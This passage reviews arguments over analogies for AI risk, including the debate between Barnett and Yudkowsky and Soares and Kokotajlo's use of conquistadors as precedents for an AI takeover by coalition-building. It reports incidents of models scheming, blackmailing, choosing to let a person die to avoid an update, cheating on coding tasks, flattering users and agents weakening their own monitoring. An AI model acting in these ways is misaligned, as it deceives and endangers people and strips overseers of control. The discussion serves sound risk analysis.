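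An EA Forum commenter disputed the premise about control, arguing that developers choose a simple loss function, which measures error, and a standard update rule rather than setting each parameter by hand, and that both would easily fit into DNA. The commenter described best practice as choosing loss functions "on vibes" and seeing what works. But the commenter overlooked the training data, which would not fit into DNA and through which developers exert much of their control. A LessWrong commenter made the better objection that the data do not fully determine an AI's values, however finely the training method adjusts the parameters. Whether that is true in practice depends on how trained networks generalize, and we cannot learn much about that from genomes or brains.

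### Moneylending, dragons and one try

Barnett and colleagues argue that people do get what they train for, using the example of a culture in which everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. They say a child raised there will very predictably come to agree. S.K. replies that people often break the norms they grew up with, for example on extramarital sex, and that evolution gave humans a drive to do what their group approves of. The second point is more damaging, because children may absorb moral views so reliably as a result of this innate drive, and the example doesn't show that an AI would have it.

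The other main claim the essay disputes is that humanity gets only one try. Barnett and colleagues quote Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that engineers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, because any failure after that would be final. Yudkowsky and Soares use a parable about people who try to enslave unfriendly dragons to answer the objection that AI might improve slowly. The dragons will "look at each other and nod and then roast you" once they are mature, however slowly they grow up.

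Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. An imaginary animal can still illustrate a point. The more serious problem is that the dragons in the parable are unfriendly by stipulation and stay that way, when the dispute is over whether developers could use the extra time to change that.

They also argue that AIs will pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which people can find and fix problems. Microsoft, for example, has an intermediate level of power, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. Genetically enhanced humans would pass through similar stages. Language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them.

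A commenter on LessWrong replied that success with weak models does not settle the "one try" problem. At some point an AI will be able to disempower humanity, and no earlier test can reproduce that situation. Current systems still misbehave in unexpected ways, even though the problem is easier now. S.K. adds that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. The GPT record is good evidence that iteration improves behaviour while people remain in control, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could win a conflict. Gradual progress would help only if lessons from the intermediate stages carried over.

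### Six incidents and "alien drives"

The book's supplement does offer evidence from real systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, attempted blackmail and tried to write self-propagating malware.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models chose to let a person die, or acted out doing so, to avoid an update.
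- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases up to psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the six behaviours what one would expect if AIs had "alien drives" that only mostly coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues call all six distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that AIs morally like humans should be at least as acceptable as the superintelligent humans that Yudkowsky and Soares seem willing to create.

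They leave out stranger cases that Yudkowsky and Soares mention on the same page: models that lapse into gibberish when they talk to each other, and a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K. adds GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, and notes that the instruction alleged to have set off the Grok incident only told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which would hardly turn an ordinary person into a Nazi.

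The six cases do not separate the two theories well, because a model that learned from human text will probably misbehave in humanlike ways whatever the cause. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* gives a more ordinary explanation for sycophancy: companies train models to be enjoyable to use, and flattery is enjoyable. On that account, the developers got the behavior they trained for, even though they did not want it. Tristan called the question of alienness a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Bouchard fairly replied that this is a different argument from the book's, but Barnett and his co-founders also need to answer it.

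Yudkowsky and Soares think a model's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly motives, since companies trained it repeatedly until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, we would have to suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. The analogy is poor because we know a great deal about people who bake for their colleagues, and because nobody produced the coworker by adjusting a brain until it seemed friendly.

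### Barnett's own standard

In 2024 Barnett wrote that his point was "not simply 'use a different analogy'". In the Mechanize essay, however, he and his colleagues say that human learning is the "more accurate analogy", and that under it the book's central claim becomes far less credible.

Their claim that gradient descent adjusts every parameter is an object-level argument, and so is the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Neither needs a comparison case. The cookie example is meant to show that a form of reasoning would also support false conclusions, and the Microsoft example is meant to show that an agent can be hard to control without being able to take over. Whether or not the examples succeed, using them this way is consistent with Barnett's standard.

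The moneylending example does conflict with "Against most AI risk analogies". It is a single case chosen to suit the conclusion, and someone arguing the opposite could choose the clergyman's son who becomes an atheist. The genetic engineering example is nearly as weak, because no one has yet seen whether gradual enhancement is safe. Barnett was writing with two co-authors and replying to a book full of analogies, which explains the lapse but doesn't make the two examples better evidence.

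### Evidence from trained models

Direct evidence about AIs has made the choice of comparison less important. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution to estimating casualties in the war in Ukraine from the average war, when reports from the war itself are available. On this view, even poor evidence about actual AIs is better than a broad comparison.

Some of that evidence favours Barnett. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them value it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 can define genetic fitness well and list traits that people might want in an even better dog. Training can also connect a model's concepts to its behaviour, as when a model recognizes a distressed user's irrational belief and gently questions it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need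 to be?* (2025), Carlsmith similarly doubts the book's premise of alien motives, because models learn from a vast amount of human writing before developers train them to be helpful.

Other evidence favours Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones, which is called emergent misalignment. According to the selective breeding post, people don't usually change so drastically after a few rewards, which also counts against Barnett's preferred comparison. Developers have a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it more generally. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in 2026 also show that models can behave unexpectedly even after extensive training, though the incident doesn't show that the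 agents had alien aims.

Neither kind of evidence is likely to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. They wrote in the supplement that lessons from language models may not apply to superintelligence, and a commenter on LessWrong guessed that they would hold the same view if none of the six incidents had happened. This lends some support to the charge that their view is unfalsifiable. But a reply on the EA Forum is right that a lack of evidence from weak systems cannot refute an argument about behavior that only very capable systems would show.

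Carlsmith thinks safety may not require getting an AI's deepest values exactly right. Developers could instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely and have few long-term goals of their own, which could tolerate more error. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, consider an AI that pursues its goals as hard as it can. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and that even a superintelligence with almost all human values could go badly wrong if it lacked one, such as a liking for novelty.

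## Using the conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

In February 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that an AI with dangerous aims might need less power to take over the world than people assume, since small parties of Spanish and Portuguese soldiers conquered huge regions in the early 1500s. Barnett objected to the essay at the time, almost four years before he posted "Against most AI risk analogies". The essay is the clearest example of what Barnett later described as using an analogy as a case in a reference class, because Kokotajlo offered the conquests as historical precedents. Kokotajlo noted that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI.

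### The three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. A revolt drove him out of the capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1520. He attacked again in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and defeated 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

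Francisco Pizarro reached the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, held him hostage for months, killed him and ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and the more limited goal of seizing the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He achieved it between 1506 and 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

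In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave in June 2020, Kokotajlo argued that a military takeover is really a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey, fights one rival at a time and uses the allies gained from each victory in the next battle. An AI might similarly begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up as its ruler. Kokotajlo wanted to refute a "simple model" in which an AI starts in a laboratory with few resources, so it would need god-like intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He had heard claims similar to this model from other researchers, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano.

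The army that took Tenochtitlán fits this account well, since only about 1% of it was Spanish. But this also means that Cortés defeated the empire with far more than 500 men. The two sides may have been similar in size by the decisive battle, so his victory is less surprising than the fact that he commanded one of them. Whether an AI could assemble such a coalition depends on who would follow it and why, and we can't learn that from people who joined Cortés because they resented Aztec rule.

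Kokotajlo also claimed that the conquistadors had better technology and cunning than their enemies, but not much better. He noted in the talk that many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some commenters thought he was underestimating the gap. One quoted a military historian who put Native American military technology "thousands of years behind" that of farming societies in the Old World. Another pointed out that small groups of horsemen had routed thousands of Inca soldiers, who had no experience of stopping a cavalry charge. After reading more, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the Spaniards' most important technology. Afonso is better evidence that a modest advantage can be enough, although one commenter thought that Portuguese ships gave him a larger advantage than a quick reading suggests.

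### The dispute over disease

Barnett thought that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause of the conquests. Native Americans had no immunity to smallpox and other Old World diseases, and Barnett read historians as saying that epidemics had done far more than strategy or weapons to defeat them. He also argued that Europeans could not conquer African societies until the late nineteenth century, because Africans already had immunity to the diseases. Many of these societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. If Barnett was right, the conquests are a reason to worry about engineered pandemics, but only weak evidence of what an AI could do with a small strategic advantage.

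Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that his conclusion would be almost unchanged even if epidemics had cut the defenders' strength by 90%. If a force with a small advantage can conquer a region 10,000 times its size, allowing for the epidemics only reduces that figure to 1,000.

Barnett did not find Afonso's success very unusual, because Afonso had mostly captured trading ports and successful military campaigns are common. Kokotajlo answered that one of the ports, Malacca, was a city-state with a much bigger population and army than Afonso's. Barnett also argued that a civilization that loses 90% of its people basically stops existing, because its chain of command falls apart. Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how much power a society loses when it loses 90% of its population, with Kokotajlo putting it at about 90% and Barnett at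 more like 99.9%. Barnett said this described his position fairly well.

The difference is large enough to decide the argument. A 99.9% loss would turn odds of 10,000 to 1 into 10 to 1. In the discussion of his talk, Kokotajlo said that from a list of the conquistadors' assets alone, he would have guessed that they could take on a force ten times their size. Their victories would therefore not be surprising if Barnett's figure is right.

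Kokotajlo at first added a caveat to his thesis: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He thought such times were common enough for the thesis to remain interesting, but Barnett thought blaming the fall of the Aztecs and Incas on mere "chaos" was close to a tautology. Kokotajlo later withdrew the caveat, saying he had read three giant history books and his original claims were correct.

His reading included a nineteenth-century history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, and he published predictions before he finished it. He was 80% confident that he would conclude Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. Afterwards he put the chance at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%. Publishing the predictions was good practice, but he judged the results himself, and a commenter warned that much better histories had appeared since. A chance somewhat above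 10% would show that Cortés could have won without smallpox, but not that he probably would have.

The commenter recommended *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall. Restall attributes the conquest mostly to disease, divisions among native peoples and Spanish steel, and thinks the expeditions would very likely have failed if any one of these had been missing. Restall's account supports Barnett's view that disease was important, but not his view that technology and strategy mattered relatively little.

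The order of events supports Kokotajlo's argument in Mexico. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had captured the emperor, ruled through him for months and fled the city, so it can help explain his return but not his first success. In Peru, the epidemic came before Pizarro. According to the account Barnett quoted, it killed the emperor and his heir, which caused the civil war. The 90% figure is probably too high for either war, since historians usually use it for the population decline over about a century of repeated epidemics. The Aztecs were also still functioning, since they held Tenochtitlán against a siege for more than two months. Even so, Kokotajlo would have done better to keep his caveat for the two American empires. Only Afonso succeeded without an epidemic or a civil war, and he was not trying to conquer an empire.

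### Counterexamples and base rates

The conquests can refute the simple model even if Barnett is right about disease. The model says a conqueror must always start out stronger than everyone else combined, so one clear exception is enough to disprove it. Barnett completely agreed that small groups with little military or strategic advantage can take over large areas. He denied only that such advantages are often sufficient by themselves. To show that they often are, Kokotajlo would need a base rate that includes failed conquests.

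Kokotajlo considered whether he had cherry-picked his cases. He argued that three such successful conquerors from one small region and period could hardly be a coincidence. Cortés and Pizarro had led him to expect similar stories from around that time, so he looked for one and found Afonso, whom he had not heard of until the day he started writing. This tested his idea, but only in a limited way, because searching for a successful conqueror does not show how many others failed.

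At the talk, someone asked about conquistadors who failed. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that there had probably been failed attempts to conquer India too. A commenter under the essay raised another possible case, Japan in the 1850s. Japan faced Western powers with much better technology but kept its independence and modernized. The commenter suggested that this was because the Japanese were not at a disadvantage in strategy and diplomacy.

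The following figures are only illustrative. They take nine as the number of failed parties, the middle of Kokotajlo's guess.

| Cases counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| The same, plus nine failed parties | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| The same, plus nine failed parties and Japan | 3 of 13 | 23% |
| The same, plus Japan but not the failed parties | 3 of 4 | 75% |

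There is a case for each of these choices. Expeditions that never met an empire could be left out because they didn't test whether a small force could defeat one, or counted because a person betting on an expedition as it set sail would have had to allow for starvation. Japan is a doubtful case because the American warships that arrived in 1853 came to demand trade, not to conquer the country. None of the rates is the chance of an AI takeover, since the table leaves out most of the world's would-be conquerors.

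The rate also depends on what counts as conquest. Nobody has conquered the whole world, so on the strictest definition the rate is zero. One commenter estimated that large premodern empires rarely grew far beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. Kokotajlo prefers a looser definition, on which people have been conquered once they have lost any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if full control takes much longer. That seems the right definition for AI, because people would care most about whether they could still reverse the outcome, but it is harder to apply, since historians would have to judge when each people lost that chance.

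### Choosing a reference class

In reply to Barnett's 2024 post, a commenter proposed rules for such comparisons. People may use analogies freely, but should treat them as weak evidence and give more weight to reference classes and models of how something works. They may also answer one analogy with another, as long as both sides soon discuss which similarities matter. The commenter warned against "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a different set of past cases. In the commenter's view, analogies and reference classes differ only by degree, and a reference class is good to the extent that nobody disputes it.

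By that test, the conquistadors are still closer to an analogy, since people disagree about which expeditions to count and why they succeeded. The test helps identify base rates that are less authoritative than they seem. But a group of like-minded people could easily agree on a bad reference class. Another commenter said that reference classes are more systematic than analogies but still leave room for motivated reasoning about which class to choose.

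Researchers have studied the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons more systematically. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Critics of these lessons point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and depends much more on private companies. Hatz argues that a comparison can be valuable despite such differences, and sometimes because of them, since it can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI.

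Some of the works she reviews do draw lessons from failures. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. One work concludes from this that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, despite its security. He infers that a leading AI developer could not count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work.

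These lessons hold up better than a general claim that AI is like the bomb, because each describes a mechanism that might also operate in AI development. However, they do not provide a base rate. Although Hatz searched the literature systematically, all 43 works draw on the history of the same technology. She also excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, so people who thought the comparison not worth pursuing are probably underrepresented. She describes another benefit, that nuclear history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, but this does not show that the proposals would work.

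### "AI is different"

In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) complains that when people who worry about AI reject a precedent that seems reassuring, they always do so in the same way. If told that societies controlled enslaved people for millennia, they answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If told that humans and chimpanzees do not strictly optimize for anything, they answer that a sufficiently intelligent system will find something to optimize. AgentMa argues that any base rate can be dismissed this way by imagining a more powerful system, so no evidence could ever count against the claim. Barnett and his co-founders made a similar charge of unfalsifiability against Yudkowsky and Soares.

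The complaint is fair against anyone who says only that AI is different. But people can often check a specific difference, as they could when Barnett said that smallpox was killing the Aztecs. For example, AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and that believers answered that a more advanced system would get around limits such as scarce computing power. But AI models now write much of the code at leading AI companies, so they already help to build their successors to some extent. This does not show that an AI can overcome a shortage of chips, but it is evidence about a claim that AgentMa thought was untestable.

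AgentMa also argues that scholars with full archives still cannot agree on what ended slavery, so abstract arguments about an unprecedented technology should fare even worse. A comment under the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, signed by an AI agent called Luci, points out that this is equally a problem for people who rely on precedents. Putting AI in a reference class with past events assumes that we know why those events turned out as they did, and the dispute over smallpox shows how uncertain that can be. Luci concludes that both sides should be very unsure, and that uncertainty favours caution when one possible outcome is much worse than the others.

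Vivek S, replying to AgentMa on the EA Forum, thinks the spread of earlier technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But the fact that electricity and television did not automate all mental work is poor evidence that AI won't, because there is a much clearer mechanism by which AI could. He sees no good alternative to conceptual analysis for estimating how likely AI is to disempower humanity. History can still help with parts of that question, such as how a weak party gains allies, but there are no past AI takeovers to count.
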